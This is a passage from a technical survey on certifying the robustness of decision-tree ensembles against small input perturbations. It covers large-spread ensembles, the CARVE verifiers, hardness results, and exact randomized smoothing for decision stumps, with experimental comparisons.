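An ensemble is large-spread for a radius $\varepsilon$ if any two thresholds $v$ and $v'$ that different trees use for the same feature satisfy

$$|v - v'| > 2\varepsilon.$$

Thresholds within a single tree can be as close together as training makes them.

An attacker with an L1, L2 or L-infinity radius of $\varepsilon$ can change a single feature by at most $\varepsilon$. To use the feature against a tree, the attacker has to move it across one of that tree's thresholds, which must therefore lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original value. If the attacker could use the same feature against two trees, each would have a threshold within $\varepsilon$ of that value, so the two thresholds would be at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, which the condition rules out.

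Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that test the same feature at 10, 12 and 17, and an attacker with a radius of 2. 12 and 17 are far enough apart, but 10 and 12 are not. Suppose the feature has the value 11, the first tree is wrong at or below 10, and the second is wrong above 12. The attacker can fool either tree with a change of about 1, but not both, because the changes go in opposite directions. A verifier that added the two changes would get 2 and raise a false alarm.

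If both trees were wrong above 12 instead, the verifier would count the same change twice and could miss a real attack.

In a large-spread ensemble, neither mistake can happen. Every attack $\delta$ splits into separate attacks $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$ on the $m$ trees, and no two of them use the same feature. Their sizes therefore combine in a simple way:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_t \|\delta_t\|_1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_t \|\delta_t\|_\infty.$$

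The verifier can find the smallest attack on each tree separately, then combine several of them into one attack that still fools all of those trees.

A model that meets the condition at one radius also meets it at every smaller radius but may not at larger ones, so the defender has to choose the largest radius of interest before training. The condition is the same for L1, L2 and L-infinity, but it is more restrictive for L1 in practice because useful L1 radii tend to be larger. For pixels between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.015 requires gaps of more than 0.03, so up to 34 trees can use the same pixel. A radius of 0.15 allows at most four trees per pixel, and no two trees can share a pixel at a radius of 0.5 or more. Under L0, trees can't share features at any radius, because the attacker can set a changed feature to any value.

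### Equal votes

In a majority vote among an odd number $m$ of trees, the attacker needs $(m+1)/2$ wrong votes. The verifier, CARVE, measures the distance from the input to the nearest wrong leaf of each tree, which is zero if the tree is already wrong. It sorts the trees by this distance, combines the $(m+1)/2$ smallest distances using the formula for the norm, and compares the result with the radius.

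Sorting is enough because every tree has exactly one vote. If an attack includes one tree and leaves out another that takes less of the budget, the attacker can swap them without losing a vote. For the same reason, only the nearest wrong leaf of each tree matters. The check takes $O(N + m \log m)$ time, where $N$ is the number of nodes in the ensemble.

The three stumps from the earlier example become three voters if we ignore their scores. Each uses its own feature, so they are large-spread at every radius. Their distances are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the attacker needs to change two votes. The two smallest distances are both 0.5, so the smallest evading change is 1.0 in L1, 0.707 in L2 and 0.5 in L-infinity. These happen to match the answers for the sum of scores.

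### Unequal scores

Boosted trees differ in how much they can move the total score, so the attacker may prefer a distant leaf with a large effect to a nearby one with a small effect. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) illustrate this with a tree that first tests $x_1 \le 10$. If this holds, the tree tests $x_2 \le 5$ and gives a score of 0.2 if true and 0.8 if false. Otherwise, it tests $x_2 \le 8$ and gives 0.3 or 0.6, respectively. The input (9.1, 0.1) has the label −1 and a score of 0.2, which the attacker wants to raise.

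| Target leaf | Gain for the attacker | L1 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 7.9 |

The last leaf is never worth choosing, because it is farther away than the first and gains less. The better of the other two depends on the rest of the ensemble. Suppose there are two copies of this tree, each testing its own pair of features, and the radius is 6. An L-infinity attacker can reach the 0.8 leaf in both trees and gain 1.2. An L1 attacker would need a radius of 9.8 to do the same. The best L1 attack within radius 6 reaches the 0.8 leaf in one tree and the 0.3 leaf in the other, for a total distance of 5.8 and a gain of 0.7.

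In general, let $G_{tj}$ be the attacker's gain from leaf $j$ of tree $t$, let $c_{tj}$ be the distance to that leaf, and let $z_{tj}$ be 1 if the attacker chooses it and 0 otherwise. The attacker's problem for $p = 1$ or $p = 2$ is to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{t,j} z_{tj}\, G_{tj} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t,j} z_{tj}\, c_{tj}^{\,p} \le \varepsilon^p \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j z_{tj} \le 1 \text{ for each tree } t.$$

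The last constraint is there because an input reaches only one leaf per tree. If $\Gamma$ is the maximum, the input is safe exactly when shifting its score by $\Gamma$ towards the wrong class leaves the label unchanged.

For L-infinity, the budget rules out only leaves farther than $\varepsilon$, so the verifier can pick the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree independently, in time proportional to the number of nodes. For L1 and L2, the trees share one budget, so the attacker faces a knapsack problem in which the items come in groups and at most one item per group can be chosen.

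The verifier, CARVE-GBM, solves this problem with a table. It first converts the distances into whole numbers $w_{tj} = \lfloor 10^\ell c_{tj}^{\,p} \rfloor$ and the budget into $Q = \lceil 10^\ell \varepsilon^p \rceil$, where $\ell$ sets the precision. Let $M(t, q)$ be the largest gain from the first $t$ trees with a budget of $q$, starting from $M(0, q) = 0$. Then

$$M(t, q) = \max\Big\{ M(t-1, q),\; \max_{j:\, w_{tj} \le q} \big[ M(t-1, q - w_{tj}) + G_{tj} \big] \Big\},$$

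and $\Gamma = M(m, Q)$. The first term leaves tree $t$ alone, and the second tries each of its leaves. For $m$ trees of depth at most $D$, this takes time of the order of $m \cdot Q \cdot 2^D$. The table resembles the one that Wang and colleagues use for stumps, but it handles deeper trees because it goes through the ensemble tree by tree instead of feature by feature.

As with stumps, rounding can make the check report an attack that doesn't exist, but it never makes the check miss a real one. With $\ell = 3$, an L1 attack on 100 trees could seem almost 0.1 smaller than it is. That is a large error, because the L1 radii in the experiments are at most 0.15. Setting $\ell = 4$ reduces the error to 0.01, and at a radius of 0.15 the table still has only about 1,500 columns.

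L2 needs more digits because squaring makes small distances much smaller. At an L2 radius of 0.015, the squared budget is 0.000225. With $\ell = 3$, every squared distance within the budget rounds down to 0, so attacking all the trees at once seems to use none of the budget. With $\ell = 6$, the budget is 225 units, which is enough to distinguish most attacks. Features that come in coarse steps, such as whole dollars, may need no rounding. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues describe their results as exact but do not report the value of $\ell$ they used, so a few of the inputs that CARVE-GBM failed to certify under L1 or L2 may be safe.

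### Is the L0 check NP-hard too?

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues state that checking large-spread boosted ensembles is NP-hard for every norm except L-infinity. Their proof for L1, a reduction from Subset Sum, is correct, but the L0 part of the theorem appears to be wrong.

For L0, the proof turns each whole number $s_i$ into $s_i$ new features and a tree that tests them one after another, so the attacker has to change all $s_i$ features to gain $s_i$. But a reduction must run in time polynomial in the length of its input, and a thirty-digit number would require a tree with about $10^{30}$ tests. The proof also appears in the 2024 preprint. In both, the reduction is claimed to be fast because it does not need to write out every leaf, but the tests alone are too many. Subset Sum is hard only when its numbers have many digits, and in those cases the construction is too large to write down.

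The table method shows that the L0 check is easy. The L0 distance to a leaf is the number of features the attacker must change, so it needs no rounding. The paper calls the method pseudo-polynomial because the budget can be arbitrarily large relative to the size of the ensemble. But the attacker can't change more than the model's $d$ features, so the verifier can cap the budget at $d$. The method then takes on the order of $N \times d$ time, which is polynomial. The L0 part of the theorem can therefore be true only if P equals NP.

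The L2 proof also contains a slip, although its conclusion is right. It uses $s_i^2$ as both the threshold and the score of each stump, and $G^2$ as both the radius and the target score. With the numbers 3 and 4 and the target 5, no selection adds up to the target, so there should be no attack. But crossing both thresholds, at 9 and 16, raises the score by 25, which meets the target score, and the L2 size of this change is about 18.4, within the radius of 25. The thresholds should be square roots instead of squares, as in the knapsack reduction by Wang and colleagues, which also produces large-spread ensembles.

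With these corrections, the exact check has the following difficulty:

| Model | L0 | L1 and L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| sums of ordinary trees | strongly NP-hard | strongly NP-hard | strongly NP-hard |
| sums of stumps | polynomial | weakly NP-hard | polynomial |
| large-spread trees, majority vote | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| large-spread trees, boosted | polynomial | weakly NP-hard | linear |

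### Two ways to train such a model

Ordinary training does not enforce the large-spread condition. Calzavara and colleagues first hoped to train a large random forest and keep only trees that satisfied the condition together. On their datasets, however, any two trees violated it, probably because the trees reused the same important features with the same thresholds. Even when compatible trees exist, finding a given number of them is NP-hard.

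The training tool, LSE, therefore also moves thresholds. It trains a forest with two to six times as many trees as needed and starts its selection with one tree chosen at random. At each step, it considers the tree that conflicts with the current selection on the fewest features. Where two thresholds are too close, it lowers the smaller one and raises the larger one by a random amount between 0.5 and 1.5 times the radius. This can create new conflicts, so LSE repeats the process for up to 100 or 500 rounds and discards the tree if conflicts remain. For larger ensembles, LSE can also divide the features into up to six groups, train a smaller forest on each, and merge the results, since trees from different groups share no features and can't conflict.

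Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot use any threshold within $2\varepsilon$ of it for the same feature. This is simpler than moving thresholds afterwards, and it lets each new tree adapt to the restriction, since boosting trains every tree to correct the errors of the previous ones. However, training may run out of permitted splits and stop early.

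### Accuracy and certificates at small radii

Both papers test how well their models tell T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST images, handwritten 2s from 6s, and spam web pages from other pages. The paper on voting also uses REWEMA, a malware dataset with 630 features. The table shows results for ensembles of 101 trees at the largest radius in the papers' direct comparison. The forests have a maximum depth of 6, and the boosted trees have up to 64 leaves. The last three columns give the certified accuracy in each norm, with a range where Silva, the verifier for ordinary forests, left inputs undecided.

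| Task and radius | Model | Accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses, 0.015 | ordinary forest | 96% | 50–52% | – | – |
| | large-spread, voting | 92% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| | large-spread, boosted | 97% | 88% | 92% | 94% |
| handwritten 2s and 6s, 0.015 | ordinary forest | 99% | 62–72% | – | – |
| | large-spread, voting | 99% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| | large-spread, boosted | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
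| malware, 0.015 | ordinary forest | 98% | 78% | – | – |
| | large-spread, voting | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| spam web pages, 0.0006 | ordinary forest | 94% | 81% | – | – |
| | large-spread, voting | 85% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| | large-spread, boosted | 97% | 96% | 96% | 97% |

The loss of accuracy seems too large for the two security tasks, although Calzavara and colleagues call it acceptable. On malware, the voting model misclassifies 12% of files instead of 2%. On web spam, its error rate rises from 6% to 15%, and its certified accuracy is only one percentage point higher than the ordinary forest's. Boosting removes most of the accuracy loss on web spam. Neither paper compares its models with ensembles trained specifically for robustness, so the gains in certified accuracy are only over undefended models.

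The L1 and L2 figures are high partly because the radii are tiny. An L1 budget of 0.015 is less than four grey levels out of 255, shared among all 784 pixels. On the malware and web spam data, the choice of norm makes almost no difference. Calzavara and colleagues explain that the large-spread models there rely more on categorical features and on features with widely scattered values, so small changes rarely cross a threshold, whichever norm measures them.

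On the handwritten digits, CARVE used about 0.03 seconds per image and 0.03 GB of memory. On an ordinary forest of the same size, Silva reached its 64 GB memory limit and left 166 images undecided even with ten minutes per image. CARVE's speed doesn't depend on the norm, so L1 and L2 checks are about as fast.

Training takes longer, but it happens only once. With 75 trees, LSE took at most 145 seconds to train on any dataset. With 101 trees and the largest radius, it took 13 seconds on malware, 137 seconds on digits and about half an hour on web spam, where many thresholds lie close together and are hard to separate.

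### Larger L1 budgets with boosting

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues also tested boosted models at L1 radii of up to 0.15, or 38 grey levels. They tuned an ordinary model and a large-spread model for accuracy, with up to 500 trees each. To compare speed, they trained a second ordinary model the same size as the large-spread one and ran the exact MILP method on it. In the table, each pair of figures lists the ordinary model first, and the times are for 500 test inputs.

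| Task | L1 radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | MILP and CARVE-GBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.05 | 97%, 97% | 87%, 89% | 74 s, 8 s |
| | 0.1 | 97%, 96% | 81%, 83% | 37 s, 4 s |
| | 0.15 | 97%, 96% | 72%, 66% | 39 s, 4 s |
| handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.05 | 99%, 99% | 82–92%, 99% | 157 s, 8 s |
| | 0.1 | 99%, 99% | 82–90%, 96% | 42 s, 3 s |
| | 0.15 | 99%, 99% | 80–88%, 84% | 46 s, 4 s |
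| spam web pages | 0.002 | 99%, 97% | unknown, 95% | 278 s, 5 s |
| | 0.003 | 99%, 96% | unknown, 93% | 179 s, 4 s |
| | 0.004 | 99%, 96% | unknown, 89% | 424 s, 5 s |

The large-spread models lose at most three points of accuracy. They are usually at least as robust as ordinary models, but this is a side effect and not guaranteed. On the clothing dataset at the largest radius, the large-spread model is six points less robust, which Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues attribute to its smaller size. They suggest choosing among large-spread models by certified accuracy as well as plain accuracy, which is practical only because the check is fast.

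CARVE-GBM was 9 to 85 times as fast as the MILP method under L1. But the MILP method took less than a second per input on average, because these ordinary models were no bigger than the large-spread ones. On the ordinary web spam model tuned for accuracy, the MILP method was too slow to give useful results within a limit of ten seconds per input. Some of the practical benefit may therefore come from training smaller models. Running the MILP method on the large-spread models would help separate this effect from that of the special verifier, but the paper does not include that test. The special verifier matters more as ensembles grow. On clothing images, its speed advantage over the older tools rose from about 10 times to more than 400 times as the number of trees increased to 125.

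Neither Silva nor CARVE-GBM is always faster under L-infinity. For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.01, Silva took 1 second and CARVE-GBM took 13. For clothing at a radius of 0.015, Silva took 3,448 seconds and CARVE-GBM took 4.

The L0 experiments suggest a way to certify much larger L1 and L2 radii. Large-spread models for L0 can't use the same feature in more than one tree, so they also meet the condition for every L1 and L2 radius. Even with this restriction, the boosted models were 99% accurate on digits and 96% accurate on both clothing and web spam. Their certified accuracy on digits was 96% against an attacker who could completely rewrite three pixels, compared with at most 65% for the ordinary model. CARVE-GBM could check the same models at an L1 radius of 0.5 or 1, using a table with more columns. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues do not report such a test, so it is unknown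 how many inputs would be safe at those radii.

### Security properties on Twitter data

The same method can limit how far an attacker can move a model's score. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues tested this on two Twitter datasets, one for detecting spam accounts, with 15 features and 4,000 test records, and one for detecting spam links, with 25 features and 63,401 test records. Some of the features are cheap to manipulate: eight for accounts and four for links. They checked three properties that Yizheng Chen and colleagues had proposed in 2021, in a weaker form that applies to each test record instead of all possible inputs:

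- **Stability:** changing one cheap feature by any amount moves the score by at most 8. The tests used the number of daily tweets for accounts and the tweet count for links.
- **Maximum score decrease:** changing a cheap feature by any amount lowers the score by at most about 3.9. The definition allows changes to several cheap features at once, but the tests allowed only one.
- **Small neighbourhood:** changing every feature by a small number of standard deviations moves the score by a limited amount. For accounts, this was 0.1 standard deviations and a limit of 5, and for links it was 1.5 standard deviations and a limit of 15.

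Every test record satisfied all three properties. Each check of a full test set took 1 to 12 seconds, and the models lost at most two points of accuracy compared with ordinary boosting.

These results are weaker than they look because the limits on the score are loose. The scores are log-odds, so a change of 8 multiplies the odds of spam by almost 3,000. A record to which the model gives a 99.9% probability of spam could pass the stability check and still end up labelled "not spam". Also, stability and maximum score decrease, as tested, concern a single feature, and small neighbourhood is an L-infinity budget with features rescaled by their standard deviations, so none of these properties involves a budget shared across features.

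### Uptake and extensions

Training for fast verification does not seem to have caught on yet. In July 2025, Gerlach and colleagues wrote that nobody had designed a training method for low verification time, although LSE, published two years earlier, is such a method. They also found that random forests from two robust training methods took about as long to verify as ordinary forests. Training for robustness therefore does not by itself make verification faster, which suggests that dedicated methods are needed.

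Both large-spread papers cover only two classes, which the reviewers of the boosting paper also noted as a limitation. The usual extension trains one model per class and picks the class with the highest score. Checking each model separately would be sound but incomplete, because it would allow the attacker the full budget against each one. An exact check would need to compare the scores of two classes under a single budget. For the table method to work, the trees of both models would have to satisfy the large-spread condition together, which would leave even fewer thresholds for each tree.

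## What does adding random noise make it possible to certify?

Randomized smoothing changes how the model makes predictions, whereas large-spread training changes the model itself so that a verifier can check it quickly. Smoothing runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and outputs the most common label. A small change to the input can shift this vote only a little, so the size of the majority gives a certified radius without a search over ways to divide the budget. For ensembles of stumps, an exact calculation can replace the random copies.

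### From a majority to a radius

Call the original classifier $f$ the base model. The smoothed model is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x + \eta) = c],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise, independent for each feature. Let $p$ be the probability of the most likely class. If $p$ is above one half, no change smaller than the radius in this table can alter the label that $g$ gives:

| Noise on each feature | Norm | Certified radius | Radius for $p = 0.9$ |
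|---|---|---|---|
| uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ | L1 | $2\lambda\,(p - \tfrac12)$ | $0.8\lambda$ |
| Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ | L2 | $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | $1.28\sigma$ |

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. If $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.4 in L1 and 0.641 in L2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the L2 formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The L1 result also dates from 2019, and Levine and Feizi (2021) prove a general form of it in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*.

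The L1 formula follows from an overlap argument. The noisy copies of $x$ fill a cube with sides of length $2\lambda$, and an attack $\delta$ shifts this cube. Along feature $i$, the shifted cube misses a fraction $|\delta_i|/2\lambda$ of the original. These fractions sum to $\|\delta\|_1/2\lambda$, so the shifted cube misses at most this fraction of the original in total. The attack can therefore lower $p$ by at most this amount, and the majority prediction stays the same as long as $\|\delta\|_1 < 2\lambda(p - \tfrac12)$.

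For L2, Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the length of the shift matters. Cohen and colleagues show that, among base models with probability $p$ at $x$, the shift lowers the probability most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. That model's probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half for every attack within the radius. They also prove that no larger radius can be certified from $p$ alone.

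Neither argument depends on how the attacker divides the budget, so there is no knapsack problem to solve. The drawback is that the certificate must hold for the worst base model with the same $p$, and the actual model is usually more robust than that.

L-infinity is the easiest norm for a box-based verifier, but smoothing handles it badly. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that if a certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise, the L-infinity radius it can usefully certify shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of features $d$ grows. For an image of 784 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28.

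### Sampling works for any ensemble

The L1 and L2 theorems hold for any base model, however deep the trees are, however many there are and whether or not they share features. The flat regions that defeat slope-based attacks don't affect the method, because it only requires running the model and counting labels.

Cohen and colleagues estimate $p$ because it usually can't be computed exactly. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to count how often the base model outputs it. From this count, they use a standard statistical method to compute a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and they put this bound into the formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

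Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On the 1,990 test images of handwritten 2s and 6s, that means up to about two false certificates on average. Most of the computation goes into the 100,000 runs per input, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still treats them as a key limitation. Tree ensembles lessen the problem because they run quickly.

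Sampling also limits the L2 radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the statistical lower bound on $p$ is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.81\sigma$. Using ten times as many copies raises this maximum only to about $4.35\sigma$. In L1, the formula limits the radius to $\lambda$, and sampling barely lowers that limit.

Ordinary predictions also require a vote over noisy copies of the input, though with fewer copies than certification. If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains. On a large image dataset, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to force abstentions by moving an input close to the edge of its certified radius. The vote there can be so close that the procedure rarely reaches a decision, even though the label of the ideal smoothed model hasn't changed.

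### An exact calculation for stumps

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) computes $p$ exactly instead of sampling. It first groups the stumps by feature, so that the score is a sum of step functions $g_j(x_j)$, as in the second section. The noise is independent for each feature, so the groups' outputs are also independent. A group outputs a given level when its noisy feature lands between two neighbouring thresholds, and the probability of this is easy to compute.

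Dynamic programming then combines the groups. Let $P_j(s)$ be the probability that the first $j$ groups add up to $s$. Adding the next group gives

$$P_{j+1}(s) = \sum_v P_j(s - v)\,\Pr[g_{j+1}(x_{j+1} + \eta_{j+1}) = v],$$

where $v$ runs over the levels of that group. After the last feature, the total probability of all scores with the original label is $p$.

The number of possible total scores could double with every feature. To prevent this, Horváth and colleagues round each leaf's score to a grid of 100 steps when they build the model, so an ensemble of $M$ stumps has at most $100M + 1$ different totals. Because the rounded scores are part of the model, the value of $p$ is exact for that model. The table method of Wang and colleagues instead rounds the attacker's distances, so it fails to certify some safe inputs.

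Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 is added to the input of the three stumps from the earlier sections. The score at the original input is 8. The first stump lowers the score by 7 when its feature reaches 0.6, which happens with probability 0.115 under the noise. Each of the other two lowers it by 5 when its feature reaches 0.5, which happens with probability 0.159.

| Features included | 8 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −9 |
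|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.885 | – | 0.115 | – | – | – |
| first and second | 0.745 | 0.140 | 0.097 | – | 0.018 | – |
| all three | 0.626 | 0.236 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The scores 8, 3 and 1 give the original label, so $p$ is 0.944. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is then 1.590, and the certified L2 radius is $0.5 \times 1.590$, or about 0.795. Estimating $p$ from 100,000 samples would typically certify a radius of about 0.785.

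### A certificate for a different classifier

The certified radius of 0.795 applies to the smoothed model, so it is consistent with the second section, where an L2 change of 0.707 was enough to flip the same three stumps without smoothing. That change raises the second and third features to 0.5. In the smoothed model, the noise then carries each of them past its threshold only half the time. At least two stumps switch with a probability of 0.31, so the original label still wins with 69% of the vote.

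A defender who computes the radius of 0.795 but deploys the base model has no guarantee at that radius. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and real security, likewise describes smoothing as certifying the smoothed classifier.

Even when $p$ is exact, the certificate also understates how robust the smoothed model is, so smoothing is incomplete, though sound. The smallest L2 change that flips the smoothed model, calculated directly, is about 0.92. The gap is wider in L1. With uniform noise between −1 and 1, $p$ is 0.8625 and the certified radius is 0.725, which is below the base model's exact L1 radius of 1.0. But the smallest L1 change that flips the smoothed model is about 1.55.

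The base and smoothed models can differ much more than this. Horváth and colleagues trained stumps on images of 2s and 6s, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and uniform noise between −2 and 2. Training put every threshold below −1 or above 1.9, outside the range of real pixel values, so the base model gives every image the same label without noise. Noise makes the thresholds informative because a white pixel then exceeds a threshold of 2 a quarter of the time, while a black pixel never does. The smoothed model was 96.2% accurate.

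### Results by norm and radius

Horváth and colleagues compared their smoothed stumps with the robust models of Wang and colleagues, who certify the base model against the worst case. Each pair in the table gives accuracy on unaltered inputs, then certified accuracy at the stated radius. The boosted versions add stumps or ensembles that focus on the examples the model can't yet certify.

| Task | Norm and radius | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed stumps | Smoothed and boosted |
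|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | L1, 1.0 | 98.5%, 64.2% | 100%, 81.0% | 100%, 83.9% |
| diabetes | L1, 0.05 | 72.7%, 68.2% | 76.0%, 69.5% | 77.9%, 72.1% |
| images of shoes | L1, 0.5 | 87.6%, 67.8% | 85.8%, 83.3% | 87.2%, 84.2% |
| handwritten 1s and 5s | L1, 1.0 | 95.5%, 83.8% | 96.6%, 94.1% | 99.3%, 98.1% |
| handwritten 2s and 6s | L1, 1.0 | 92.3%, 66.5% | 96.3%, 93.9% | 96.6%, 94.1% |
| breast cancer | L2, 0.7 | 91.2%, 60.6% | 100%, 75.2% | 100%, 82.5% |
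| diabetes | L2, 0.05 | – | 77.3%, 68.2% | 79.9%, 71.4% |
| images of shoes | L2, 0.4 | 75.5%, 51.5% | 86.8%, 81.2% | 91.0%, 84.5% |
| handwritten 1s and 5s | L2, 0.8 | 95.6%, 63.4% | 95.8%, 91.6% | 99.2%, 96.3% |
| handwritten 2s and 6s | L2, 0.8 | 86.3%, 23.0% | 96.3%, 89.6% | 96.3%, 89.6% |

The largest gain is on 2s and 6s in L2, where certified accuracy rises from 23.0% to 89.6%. The training, the way the model predicts and the certificate all changed together, so this gain should not be credited to a better verifier. A better verifier can only close the gap to the exact answer, and the method of Wang and colleagues already came within about 0.1 percentage points of it in the L1 tests on stumps in the fourth section, although at smaller radii. For L1 at least, most of the gain probably comes from the new models being more robust.

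The exact calculation of $p$ accounts for little of the gain at these radii. On images of the digits 1 and 5 with Gaussian noise of 0.5, sampling certified 87.3% at an L2 radius of 1.0, and the exact method certified 87.5% with the same stumps. The difference appears beyond a radius of about 1.9, the largest that sampling can certify here. At 2.0, sampling certified nothing and the exact method certified 65.3%. The exact method also cannot produce a false certificate because of an unlucky sample, and it took less than a thousandth of a second per image.

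The theorem covers any ensemble, but the certificates are useful only if the ensemble can classify noisy inputs, so training under noise is essential. When Horváth and colleagues trained stumps on clean images of 2s and 6s, then smoothed them with a noise level of 0.25, the accuracy was 51.9%, which is what a model gets by always choosing the same label. Training on randomly perturbed copies of the images raised the accuracy to 96.3%, with 85.9% certified at an L2 radius of 1.0. Their own training method raised the certified share slightly, to 86.3%. For each possible threshold, it computes the exact probability that a noisy training example falls on either side, then chooses the threshold and leaf scores that make the correct labels most likely.

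A high average certified radius can be misleading, because a model that ignores its input is perfectly stable. With a noise level of 4, the collapsed stumps from clean training had an average certified L2 radius of 12.2, compared with 1.7 for the useful model.

The L1 radii are far larger than any in the large-spread experiments, where boosted trees reached a certified accuracy of 84% on 2s and 6s at a radius of 0.15. The smoothed stumps reach 94.1% at a radius of 1.0 and, with more noise, 82.7% at 5.0. They are less accurate on unaltered images, at about 96% compared with 99%. The drop is larger on images of shoes, from 95.0% with ordinary training to 87.2% for the boosted L1 model and 91.0% for the boosted L2 model.

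The tabular results are less reliable because the test sets are small. When Horváth and colleagues repeated the breast cancer experiment on five splits of the data, the L2 model's accuracy averaged 93.3%, not 100%. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 averaged 15.5%, with a standard deviation of 21.5 points. Results on a larger set of emails were steadier. The L1 spam detector was 89.1% accurate, and its certified accuracy was 80.6% at a radius of one standard deviation, shared among 57 features. The L2 detector's certified accuracy at the same radius was 40.9%.

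### Numbers and categories together

Gaussian noise makes little sense for a category such as "employed" or "married", so Horváth and colleagues add no noise to categorical features and consider the worst case for them instead. They limit the attacker to an L1 or L2 radius for the numerical features and, separately, to a number of categorical features that the attacker may change completely.

For categorical features, the verifier reuses the L0 check for stumps from the second section. It finds the largest drop in score that the permitted category changes can cause and subtracts it from every score in the noise distribution. It then computes $p$ and the radius as before. Suppose the three-stump model also had a categorical feature that could lower the score by 2. The score of 1 would become −1, which changes the label, so $p$ would fall from 0.944 to 0.863 and the L2 radius from 0.795 to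 0.546.

Horváth and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including Adult and Credit. Adult has eight categorical and six numerical features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Credit has 13 categorical and seven numerical features and concerns the risk of default. The table shows balanced certified accuracy (the average over the two classes) at three L2 radii, measured in standard deviations of the numerical features.

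| Dataset | Features in the model | Categories changed | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | numerical only | – | 74.9% | 42.4% | 14.5% |
| | both | 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% |
| | both | 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| | both | 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Credit | numerical only | – | 56.1% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| | both | 0 | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| | both | 1 | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
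| | both | 2 | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% |

Adding categorical features helps a great deal against an attacker who can change only numerical features, because the categorical features still point to the right label. At a radius of 1.0, models with both kinds of feature do better than models with only numerical features, even if the attacker also changes two categorical features.

These figures are weak guarantees, though. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced certified accuracy of 50% against every attack. On Credit, the smoothed model's balanced certified accuracy falls to about that level when the attacker can change a single category, even if no numerical feature changes. The Credit results also depend heavily on the choice of test data. Over five splits, the balanced accuracy without an attack averaged 65.3% instead of 74.1%.

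The method relies on the stump structure to find the worst change of category. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) remove the need for stumps in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* by also adding noise to the categories, replacing some of them at random. They show that certifying numerical and categorical features separately and combining the results isn't enough, because a joint attack can stay within both radii and still succeed. Their certificate covers any base model, including boosted trees, but it relies on sampling. Their only tabular test used a linear model on Adult. They certified more than 30% of records up to an L2 radius of 1.9 when the attacker could change no categories, and no records beyond 0.75 when the attacker could change two.

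### Deeper trees

The exact calculation requires splitting the score into parts that are independent under the noise. Stumps that share a feature can go into one group because their sum depends only on that feature's value. Deeper trees that share a feature usually depend on other features too, and their outputs are correlated, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong $p$. Grouping all trees that share features would soon put nearly every tree in an ordinary ensemble into one group, and the number of leaf combinations would grow very large.

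A single tree is still easy, because the probability of reaching a leaf is the product, over the features, of the probability that the noisy value lies within the leaf's interval. Horváth and colleagues note that the method also works for ensembles in which no two trees share a feature, with each tree as its own group. The large-spread models for L0 attacks in the previous section meet this condition. Smoothing them exactly would be a natural experiment, but neither group of researchers reports trying it.

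There is unlikely to be a fast method that computes $p$ exactly for all tree ensembles. In the 3-SAT construction from the second section, suppose every feature starts at 0.5, so that symmetric noise makes each variable true with probability one half. The probability of a positive score is then the share of assignments that satisfy every clause. Computing this share exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether any such assignment exists. Sampling avoids this difficulty because it only estimates $p$ to within a small error.

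Horváth and colleagues consider the restriction to stumps unimportant in practice because ensembles of deeper trees are much more sensitive to attacks, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the fourth section's L1 comparison, the deeper trees had a lower verified error than the stumps on four of the five tasks, though only at small radii. Unlike a sum of stumps, deeper trees can also capture interactions between features.

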